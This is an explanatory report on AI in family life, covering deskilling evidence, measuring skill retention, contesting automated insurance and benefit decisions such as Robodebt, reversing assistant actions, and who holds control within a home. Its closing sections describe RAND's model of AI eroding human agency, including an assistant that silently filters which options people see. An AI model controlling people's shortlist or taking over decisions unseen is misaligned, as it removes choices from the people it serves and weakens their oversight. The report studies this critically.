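The study compared two periods without randomising, so something else may have changed between them. More of the patients in the earlier period were women and fewer had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but Zhou suspects the adjustment was incomplete. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

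Even if AI caused the fall, doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have been paying less attention on the days without AI. A Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, though there was no clear change after adjustment for differences between patients.

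Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps even while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The confidence interval also includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

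The closest evidence on the effect of many years of use comes from a 2018 study of accountants, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* They had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for over a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a single case, but it looks more like a loss of skill than anything in the experiments, and accounting is fairly similar to household paperwork.

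### Satellite navigation

Households have already handed over navigation to GPS on a large scale. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal on virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers and found that spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test.

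Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up was unplanned and included only thirteen people. They argue that GPS caused the decline, since the heavier users had not taken it up out of a feeling that their sense of direction was poor. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) suggest in *How is GPS used?* that people who navigate badly may also use GPS more, and that GPS use and poor navigation may reinforce each other. They also found that people adjust their GPS use to how well they know an area and most often want traffic information and arrival times, which they couldn't get from remembering the streets.

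In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled the research. People who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well (a correlation of −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). The correlation between GPS use and actually finding the way was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Miola and colleagues judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

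All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Of the six that had people navigate with or without GPS, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more, and two found no difference. Roughly this pattern would appear if poor navigators choose GPS, although an experiment lasting an afternoon could miss an effect that takes years. The kind of use seems to matter here too. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), people who used GPS to orient themselves did better on a map task, even though they also reported depending on it more.

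After about two decades of widespread GPS use, researchers still cannot say with much confidence how far it has reduced people's ability to navigate, because few of them measured that ability before people started using GPS. Household researchers could avoid this mistake with AI by measuring what people can do before they start using it, but for many homes it is already late to do so.

### Measuring retention

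Retention is a person's unaided score now divided by their unaided score before:

*retention* = *score now* / *score before*

A drop in unaided test scores means little without a comparison, because scores change for many reasons. Suppose a group of parents take two equally difficult tests of household paperwork without AI, two years apart. Scores fall from 80 to 68 among those who use an assistant heavily, and from 80 to 76 among similar parents who use little AI.

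| | Before | Now | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Similar people who use little AI | 80 | 76 | 4 | 0.95 |

The comparison group, who used little AI, also lost four points, perhaps because they had grown older or bored with the test. If the groups are otherwise alike, heavy use accounts for the other eight of the 12 points the heavy users lost. On the same assumption, the heavy users kept 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89%, of the score they would have had without heavy use.

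It is hard to find groups that are otherwise alike. Parents may have started using an assistant heavily because a new job or a sick relative left them no time for paperwork. If those parents would have lost nine points anyway, AI would account for only three. Testing everyone twice before they adopt the assistant would show whether the groups' scores were already diverging. Better still, a researcher could ask a randomly chosen half of the families to keep doing one task by hand, such as the monthly budget.

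The ratio also works badly for anyone still learning. If a teenager who uses AI heavily improves from 40 to 50 while a similar teenager improves from 40 to 60, their retention ratios are 1.25 and 1.5. Neither has lost anything, but the first has missed half the improvement the other made. For children, and for adults learning something new, comparing the gains directly is better.

Researchers also have to make sure that people don't use AI during the unaided test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, and the problem stopped when Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. AI use may be harder to prevent in a home, where most people have a phone within reach.

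The test should record skipped questions and the time people spent. Offering a small reward for correct answers on a randomly chosen half of the questions would show how much of a low score comes from not trying.

### Which household skills to test

There is no point in testing everything an assistant does. A skill is worth testing if mistakes are expensive or hard to see, if people need it to judge the assistant's work, or if it is slow to relearn. Five seem like good candidates:

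| Skill | A possible test without AI | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | Decide from last month's statements whether the family can afford a £600 repair | People need it to notice overspending or a wrong payment |
| Reading a contract | Find the excess and two exclusions in an unfamiliar policy | Otherwise a bad policy stays hidden until there is a claim |
| Finding the way | Reach an address across town without a phone | Phones run out of battery |
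| Writing a difficult message | Tell the grandmother that a visit is off | Only the writer knows what they mean |
| Helping a child learn | Explain a problem to the fourteen-year-old, who then solves a similar one alone | It affects the child's skills as well as the parent's |

Reading a contract probably deserves the most attention, because the parents would need that skill to catch the assistant's errors. Finding the way deserves the least, but it is still useful to include because the GPS research provides ready-made tests and a baseline for comparison.

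The difficult message task is the hardest to score. A stranger might well prefer the assistant's version, so marks for style would reward the wrong thing. A more useful assessment would note whether the parent finished the message, then ask them a week later whether it said what they meant.

In the last row, the parent's explanation matters only if the child can then do the work. A parent who can no longer explain fractions will probably send the child to the assistant. If the assistant supplies answers, the school mathematics trial suggests that the child may learn less without realising it.

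### Whether lost skills matter

Most lost skills do not matter much. Few people can shoe a horse or do long division quickly, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Practice takes time, and a parent who keeps up the skill of comparing tariffs has less time for other things. If an assistant does the job better and more cheaply, it can be sensible to let the skill go. On this view, a retention score of 0.85 only reflects the loss of skills people no longer need.

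One of the three main replies is that assistants sometimes fail, or companies withdraw them. The accountants found out what they had forgotten only when their system was gone. For most household tasks, though, a few days without an assistant would be merely annoying. The reply is stronger for skills that a family needs immediately or that take months to rebuild.

People also need some skill to spot the assistant's errors. The developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on this skill, and Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983. This doesn't mean parents must be able to do everything the assistant does. They could forget how to search forty insurers and still be able to read the one policy it recommends.

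Being able to do a task without the AI also gives a household bargaining power. Suppose a parent could do the family's paperwork in three hours a month and values an hour at £15. An assistant that does it for them is then worth at most £45 a month, and they can cancel if the price goes above that. If they have lost the skill and would need eight hours, they would pay up to £120.

When AI assistants compete, a family that can switch between them does not need its own skills to cope with a failure or a price rise, and it could have one assistant check another's work. This is a good argument as long as switching is easy and the assistants do not fail together or share the same faults. But when two assistants recommend different policies, someone still has to decide which to believe, and being able to read a policy helps.

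## Whether automated decisions can be challenged

Being able to read a policy also helps when the insurer turns down a claim. Insurers, benefit offices, lenders, landlords and online platforms make decisions about a family, often with software. The household's delegation rate excludes these decisions because they were never the family's to delegate. But a family can have contestability, the practical ability to learn of an automated decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

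### From a wrong decision to a correction

Suppose the parents claim for a flooded kitchen, and the insurer's software refuses because it has misread the date of the damage. To put this right, they have to get through five steps:

1. Learn that software made the decision or helped to make it.
2. Get a reason they can use, such as the date the software relied on. "Your claim does not meet our criteria" would not be enough.
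3. Appeal before the deadline.
4. Reach a person with the power to change the decision.
5. Win, and get the money while it still helps.

The table follows 1,000 households that each receive an adverse decision. The numbers are invented, and 100 of the decisions are wrong.

| | Households | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an adverse decision | 1,000 | |
| Learn of the automation | 600 | 60% |
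| Understand the reason | 300 | 50% |
| Appeal | 30 | 10% |
| Reach a person who can change it | 24 | 80% |
| Win | 12 | 50% |

Half of the appeals that a person reviews succeed, but even if all 12 successful appeals were against wrong decisions, they corrected only 12 of the 100 errors. The other 88 households are still living with a mistake.

The largest proportional drop is at the third step, where 270 of the 300 households that understand the reason do nothing. Many of them are right not to appeal, since most decisions were correct. If errors are as common among these households as among the rest, about 30 of the 300 received a wrong decision. So even if all 300 appealed and every deserving case won, the process would correct only about 30 of the 100 errors. The other 70 affect households that never learned of the automation or never understood the reason, and a better appeals process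 would not help them.

People can often appeal a decision without knowing that software was involved, so the sequence is stricter than real life in this respect. A patient can dispute an unpaid bill without knowing, for example. Knowing about the software matters more when the same faulty rule has decided thousands of cases, because a household that knows can challenge the rule as well as the result.

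A household may receive only one or two serious adverse decisions a year, so percentages like these make sense only for groups. For a single household, a researcher could instead record how far each challenge got.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the example, the true error rate is 10% and the reversal rate among reviewed appeals is 50%. The rates differ because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal. If the 30 households that appealed had been chosen at random, only about three would have received a wrong decision.

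The best public figures on whether automated decisions can be challenged come from US health insurers, which have to report denials and appeals to the federal government. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers privately run plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

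| 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Payment for care already given | Approval for care not yet given |
| Denials | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Denials that led to an appeal | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Appeals that changed the decision | 37% | 81% |
| Denials reversed on appeal, as a share of all denials | 0.1% | 9% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rows above it. (For HealthCare.gov plans, KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed, but the published counts, 165,863 out of 262,982, work out at 63%.)

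Out of every 100 Medicare Advantage denials, patients or their doctors appealed between 11 and 12. Insurers reversed about nine of those and upheld about two. Nobody tested the other 88 or so. From the appeals data alone, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from about 9%, if all of the untested denials were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong. The share of appeals that insurers reversed, about four in five, is therefore not the error rate. Smart Insurance AI (2026), a blog, confuses the two when it calls a similar reversal rate for two insurers' automated systems a "four-in-five error rate".

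Even the 9% may include decisions that were reasonable when the insurer made them. KFF notes that a reversal could mean the original request lacked required documents. The patient may have faced a delay either way, so this matters more for judging the insurer than for judging the effect on the household.

Low appeal rates are hard to interpret too. For HealthCare.gov plans, insurers attributed 25% of in-network denials to administrative reasons, such as a duplicate bill or a missing detail, and only 5% to a lack of medical necessity. Few people would appeal over a duplicate bill. Sometimes the insurer pays a new claim that replaces the original, but the original still counts as a denial in the data. But many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.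 People in HealthCare.gov plans filed at least 5,881 of these outside appeals in 2024, about 4% of the denials insurers had upheld.

Comparing insurers' appeal outcomes does not help much in judging how often their initial decisions are wrong. Among large Medicare Advantage companies, the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Centene may make careless initial decisions, or it may review appeals generously. If an insurer rejected every appeal, that share would fall to zero even if many of its initial decisions were wrong.

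These are also counts of claims, and one patient can have many. Rogin, Mufson and Immell, reporting for PBS, described about 73 million denied claims in 2023 as 73 million Americans with denied claims. Surveys come closer to a household measure. In a January 2026 KFF poll, a third of insured adults said an insurer had refused in the past two years to cover something their doctor had prescribed.

The error rate among denials that nobody appealed is missing, but an independent reviewer could estimate it by examining a random sample. If 20 of 200 sampled denials were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 15%, a far narrower range than 9% to 98%.

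### Known and alleged uses of algorithms

The categories insurers use to report denials do not show whether software made or recommended the decision. Some programmes do disclose their use of AI. In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states that requires prior approval for certain services in traditional Medicare, and it has announced that the trial will test the use of AI in the approval process. A patient in Ohio, one of the six states, can therefore find out that AI might be involved.

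The role of software in private insurers' decisions is often disputed. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth has used for patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The families of two deceased patients sued the company in November 2023. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an account by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes both sides' positions. The families allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off necessary care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replies that the tool supports care planning and that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary.

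Some evidence fits the allegation without proving it. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after 2019, when it started using nH Predict and the company behind it, but managers could have tightened their policy at the same time for other reasons. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health publication STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is right, doctors might have had little room to disagree with the algorithm even if they signed every denial.

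In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including the names of staff who took part in denying care to 300 patients. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) changed the deadlines for deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action. No court has found that the algorithm made the decisions. DistilINFO, a health news site, describes similar accusations against Cigna and Humana.

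UnitedHealth had asked to address first whether anyone had used nH Predict on the plaintiffs' own claims. So the families had needed a lawsuit just to attempt the first of the five steps, and both patients had died by then, so a correction could not benefit them.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a government scheme raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of people for more than four years. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme began when the Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The department used "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year and compares the result with what they reported while on benefits.

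Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Their total earnings of A$19,500, averaged over 26 fortnights, come to A$750 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and the calculation produces a debt. The calculation uses ordinary arithmetic rather than AI, but it would look much the same to the household.

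The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its report in July 2023.

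Households had noticed much earlier, and by the end of 2016 the scheme had already drawn heavy public criticism. Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and it rejected the reasoning behind the debts. The Canberra Times reports that the royal commission found the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on averaging. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that the tribunal had rejected the reasoning.

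Of these early signs, the tribunal decisions were much better evidence than the criticism in 2016, because an independent reviewer had examined the calculation. Any large effort to recover debts will produce complaints, including some from people who do owe the money, so the criticism did not show that the scheme was unlawful. A researcher following several hundred households on benefits could have asked to see their letters and tribunal results, and might have noticed that tribunals kept rejecting averaging, though this is easy to see in hindsight. The obvious aggregate statistic, the amount of money recovered, would have made the scheme look successful during the same years.

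In Robodebt, a household could complete all five steps and have its debt cancelled, yet leave the faulty method in place for everyone else. If the department had rechecked every debt it had calculated the same way, a few successful appeals could have corrected thousands of errors. A measure of contestability should therefore record whether a correction spreads to similar cases. Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this, including one for a system to bring important tribunal cases to departments' attention. Another, listed by The Standard, calls for a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review.

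When the Royal Commission's report came out, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* warned that debt letters still gave little information about why or how a debt had arisen, and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

### What the law gives people

In the European Union, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It largely prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In both of these cases, the person can still contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

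Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision falls outside it if a person has meaningfully taken part. An official who approves whatever the software recommends is much like the parent tapping "approve" on the train, and such approval should not count as meaningful. But the household cannot see how much thought the official gave to the case.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a court case that strengthened the second step. An Austrian woman wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that held the data refused to explain why, citing trade secrets as one reason. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. BEUC concludes that an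 explanation must tell people enough to decide whether to complain and what to complain about.

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right can cover cases where an official signed off. The list includes creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home insurance, so Article 86 would not help with the flooded kitchen. Article 86 also does not require anyone to change the decision.

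It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy law think tank FPF, confirms that the amendments adopted that summer did not change this date. Article 86 has no separate date, so it formally applies now. But the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, which will now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it before then, though a court could disagree.

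Older systems may be exempt for longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A benefit office with an old system might therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 for several years, although the GDPR would still apply.

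People who get an explanation may also struggle to find somebody to complain to. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that several member states had still not appointed the authorities responsible for supervising certain AI systems.

The United Kingdom has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to prohibit fully automated decisions, with some exceptions, and now generally allows them with safeguards. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the tighter restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

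It isn't clear that British households have become less able to contest automated decisions. They will probably face more of them, but they still have a right to challenge them, and if people use that right, it could be worth more than an unenforced ban. Figures on how many people object, and with what results, would help settle this.

So far these laws have produced few such figures. An explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 goes to the person who asked for it, and neither law requires organisations to publish how many people asked, appealed or won. The AI Act's register will list high-risk systems, and Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept a duty to register systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules. A household could look up whether a lender's system is registered, but not how often its decisions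 are wrong. The UK may produce better figures, because a new legal regime for data protection complaints began there on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. If the regulator counted these complaints and separated out those about automated decisions, it would have a figure for the third step.

American insurance rules, which have little to do with AI, produce better data on appeals than these European laws. The data should also improve, since the US government is testing more detailed reporting for Medicare Advantage in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. It would be useful to add a question about whether software recommended the denial.

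### Appeals written by AI

AI could also make it easier to challenge automated decisions. An appeal takes time and a close reading of the policy, which language models can do quickly. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a product from Counterforce Health that drafts an appeal from the denial letter and insurance documents a patient uploads. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, reports that several businesses and nonprofits have launched tools for disputing claims and medical bills.

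These tools probably help most at the second and third steps, which together lost 570 of the 1,000 households in the invented example. Suppose that AI raises the number of appeals from 30 to 90, that 80% still reach a person, and that 24 of those 72 succeed. The reversal rate falls from 50% to 33% because some of the new appeals are weak, but the process corrects 24% of the errors instead of 12%. Anyone tracking only the reversal rate would wrongly think that households had become less able to get errors corrected.

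The gain depends on how companies respond. If an insurer used software to screen the 90 appeals and sent only 30 to a person, and a third of those won, it would correct ten errors. Households would then appeal three times as often as before, with less success.

There is no good evidence yet on which of these is happening. The tools exist, but independent figures on how often their appeals succeed are lacking. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then stayed almost the same in 2024. Most of these tools are newer than that, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 will be more informative. Even then, an increase would not prove that AI caused it, since appeal rates were already rising before chatbots were widespread.

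An AI-written appeal can make a family more dependent on its assistant while giving the family more control over its affairs. Koh, the parent in Singapore who learned enough from a chatbot to question his son's clinicians, is a similar case. The parents with the flooded kitchen do not need to be able to write the letter themselves, but they need to notice if it gives the wrong date.

### Undoing what the assistant did

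The same steps apply to things the assistant does on the family's behalf. If it buys, sends or cancels something, the parents have to find out, understand why, object, reach whoever can reverse it, and do so in time. The last step is often the hardest, because each action has its own deadline. An action is reversible in practice only if

*time to notice* + *time to undo* < *time available*

These invented cases show how much the time available can vary:

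| What the assistant did | Family notices after | Time available | Can the family undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered four bottles of detergent | One day | Two weeks | Yes, by returning three |
| Ordered fish for a family that hates it | One day | Until the shop packs the order | No |
| Sent a message to the grandmother | Two days | Until she reads it | No, the parents can only apologise |
| Cancelled the old home insurance a month too early | Three weeks | Until something goes wrong | Perhaps, but not for a flood in the meantime |

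A useful household measure would be the share of the assistant's actions that the family could still undo when it found out about them. Better notifications would raise this share, and so would a delay before the assistant sends a message or cancels an insurance policy, but a weekly summary that nobody reads would not. The measure should count serious actions separately, because a large number of returnable grocery orders could otherwise hide a policy cancellation that the family couldn't reverse.

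Nobody seems to have published figures on how often households reverse an assistant's actions. A low number would be ambiguous, since a family may have had nothing it wanted to reverse. A researcher could instead ask the family to cancel one harmless order each month without the assistant's help, and record how long it took and who in the home managed to do it.

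## Who inside the home holds control

The parent who set up the assistant chose its goals, knows the password and gets the notifications. That parent might cancel an order the assistant placed in two minutes, while the other parent cannot find the account it came from. As the family relies on the assistant more, the first parent may gain control while a partner, a child or an older relative loses it.

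Household-level figures can miss a shift in control from one family member to another. Suppose each parent used to make five of every ten household decisions, and now one makes nine and the other makes one. People still make all ten, so the delegation rate is still zero. Interviewing only one parent might also miss the change, because the parent who gained control could truthfully report that life has become easier to manage.

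### Living with devices that someone else set up

Most of the evidence comes from smart homes, where people run lights, heating, locks and cameras through apps and automatic rules. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examined the tensions this causes between people who live together. The study had a sample of 18, according to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), so it can show how an imbalance arises but not how common it is.

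*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) summarises an earlier study in which the more technically skilled members of a household could use more of the devices' functions, knew more about what the devices and other people were doing, and could restrict what others did. They sometimes shut people out by accident. A new thermostat may respond only to people who have the app, whereas anyone can turn a dial on the wall.

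Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the person who adds new functions to a smart home the "pilot" and the others "passengers". Their online survey suggested that this division is common in shared homes. In interviews, they found that a smart home reflects its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, gave notebooks of tasks to 35 people in 16 homes. On a floor plan, the people who had set up the system usually drew how the devices connected, while the others mostly marked where each device was. One of the others said, "I'm the one who just uses it." This does not have to be a complaint, as another had thought the system unnecessary but came to find it a relief. The sample probably leans towards contented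 households, because the researchers recruited from a smart-home provider's Facebook group and both people had to want to take part.

Which household member ends up with less control depends partly on gender. Schulz and colleagues cite several studies in which men tended to set up and maintain the technology. In *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, a study of 31 Australian early adopters, Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues note that interest in the technology had been especially low among women.

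The software often makes the imbalance worse. Sikder, Babun and colleagues point out in *Who's Controlling My Device?* that traditional access controls assume one trusted user manages the devices. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a study by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues of how people manage smart homes, described the result: "If I add a routine in the Tapo app, [my wife] can't change it" (quoted in the talk slides).

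Better settings would not necessarily fix unequal control within a home. Zeng and Roesner built an app that let households set permissions by person, role and location, and tested it in seven homes for a month. Some participants did not need the restrictions because they already treated each other considerately. Others wanted complicated combinations of rules, but supporting these made the app harder to use. The study deliberately excluded abusive relationships, where unequal access to passwords matters far more.

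A list of permissions is weak evidence of who holds control, because a partner without the password may get anything changed just by mentioning it, while a partner with full access may not dare to use it.

### People outside the family

Sometimes the person in control does not live in the home. In *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024) surveyed people who share a home with non-relatives and analysed Reddit posts. They found that some landlords controlled devices from outside the home. Most residents with landlord-controlled devices had never received details of what data the devices collected or who saw it. One Reddit user worried about a former flatmate who had moved out on bad terms but could still enter the home.

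People who work in a home may have even less control. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, compared 30 interviews from 2022 about smart homes in Jordan with 28 from 2025, including 16 with returning participants. Jordan had passed a data protection law in 2023 but did not make clear how it applied inside private homes. Households that had justified monitoring domestic workers as a security measure began to justify it as legal. Migrant workers who objected could not simply leave, because the country's sponsorship system requires the employer's written approval to resign or change jobs.

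### Children and older relatives

Parents normally decide what a child may use, and they should. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI in family education, describes a storytelling robot for which parents choose the vocabulary and themes, as well as research in which parents decide whether children get AI-supported learning at all. A fourteen-year-old with less control than their parents has not necessarily lost anything. A child having less say than a year earlier would be more worrying, for instance because the assistant now plans dinners the child used to help choose.

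Parents and children may also want different things from the same assistant. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), a 15-year-old boy said using ChatGPT "feels like I'm really talking to a friend", while parents imagined future AI agents overseeing what children did online. If one assistant did both jobs, a child might confide in it without realising it would report to a parent.

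Some children cannot easily object to monitoring in words. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) describes children who turned away from a camera or covered its lens. Whether these actions counted as refusals depended partly on an adult recognising them as such. Monitoring also gave some children more freedom, because their caregivers let them go further on their own, but the caregivers kept the final say when they judged the danger to be high. Most of the evidence came from caregivers rather than from the children.

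Control often passes from older people to their caregivers over time. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) found that older adults wanted to control an AI agent while they were healthy and hand control to their caregivers as their health declined. Earlier research on home monitoring had found tension between older people and their adult children over who controlled the data, and the paper suggests that the difference may come from how people see the technology's role. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), older adults wanted to be able to switch an agent off and to oversee what it shared about them, particularly with healthcare providers.

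A grandmother who moves in with her family and asks them to run the assistant for her is exercising her agency, but she might be losing it if they take over because it is quicker. The assistant's settings would look the same in both cases, so a researcher should record who proposed the change and whether she could reverse it.

### One assistant with several users

A chatbot can take instructions in ordinary language, which could help people who find smart-home apps confusing, but it still needs a way to handle disagreements between the people using it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that developers mostly train language models to serve one user. When several people write to the same assistant, the software typically puts all their messages into a single "user" role.

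In tests of 26 models with simulated colleagues of different ranks, nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the colleagues' requests conflicted. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Many models also became worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. The privacy score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

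The benchmark used workplace scenarios with explicit rules about whose instructions came first. A couple has no such ranking, so their assistant would have to weigh one person's wishes against the other's, which the benchmark did not test. Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn that building in seniority could reinforce existing inequalities. At home, the equivalent would be an assistant that favours whoever opened the account.

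### Decisive coalitions

A more formal way to describe who holds control comes from Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. The report uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive between two options if the group picks the first whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

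Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which people could lose agency:

- Fewer humans take part in the decision.
- AI systems gain a deciding role.
- AI systems control which options reach the people who decide.

RAND's model is about collective decisions in government, the economy and society. RAND has not applied it to a family's home insurance, which is used here only as an illustration. At first, both parents must agree before the policy renews. Later, the assistant proposes a renewal and one parent's approval is enough. Finally, the assistant renews the policy alone.

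| | At first | Later | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalition | Both parents | One parent and the assistant | The assistant |
| Size | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Human share | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The coalition's size does not change between the first two stages, even though one parent has lost their say and the assistant has gained one. The human share falls, but it cannot show which parent dropped out. It would also miss a change that did not involve the assistant, staying at 100% if one parent started renewing the policy alone. Inside a home, the researcher needs to record the coalition's members by name.

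The assistant belongs in the middle column, as a necessary member, only if the parent no longer has the login or cannot manage the renewal without help. If the parent could easily renew on the insurer's website, the parent would be decisive alone and the assistant would just be a convenience.

### Control over the shortlist

Now suppose both parents still have to approve the policy, but the assistant has compared 40 insurers and shows them three. Anyone counting who is asked to approve it would find two humans and no AI, as in the first column, even though the assistant has ruled out 37 insurers that neither parent saw. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about the options an AI system had excluded.

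The model defines decisiveness between pairs of options, so it can be used to measure the difference. Forty insurers make 780 pairs, and the parents can choose within only three of them. This count overstates the assistant's power, since nobody needs to compare the thirtieth-best policy with the thirty-first. Somebody has to shorten the list, and insurance brokers did so long before AI. The important question is whether the assistant excluded a policy that the parents would have preferred.

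A researcher could test this by asking each parent to write down what they want before the assistant shows them anything. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas first because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him. The researcher could then show the parents a few of the excluded policies that match what they wrote. If they regularly prefer one of these, the shortlist is leaving out policies they would rather have, even if they approved every policy they bought.

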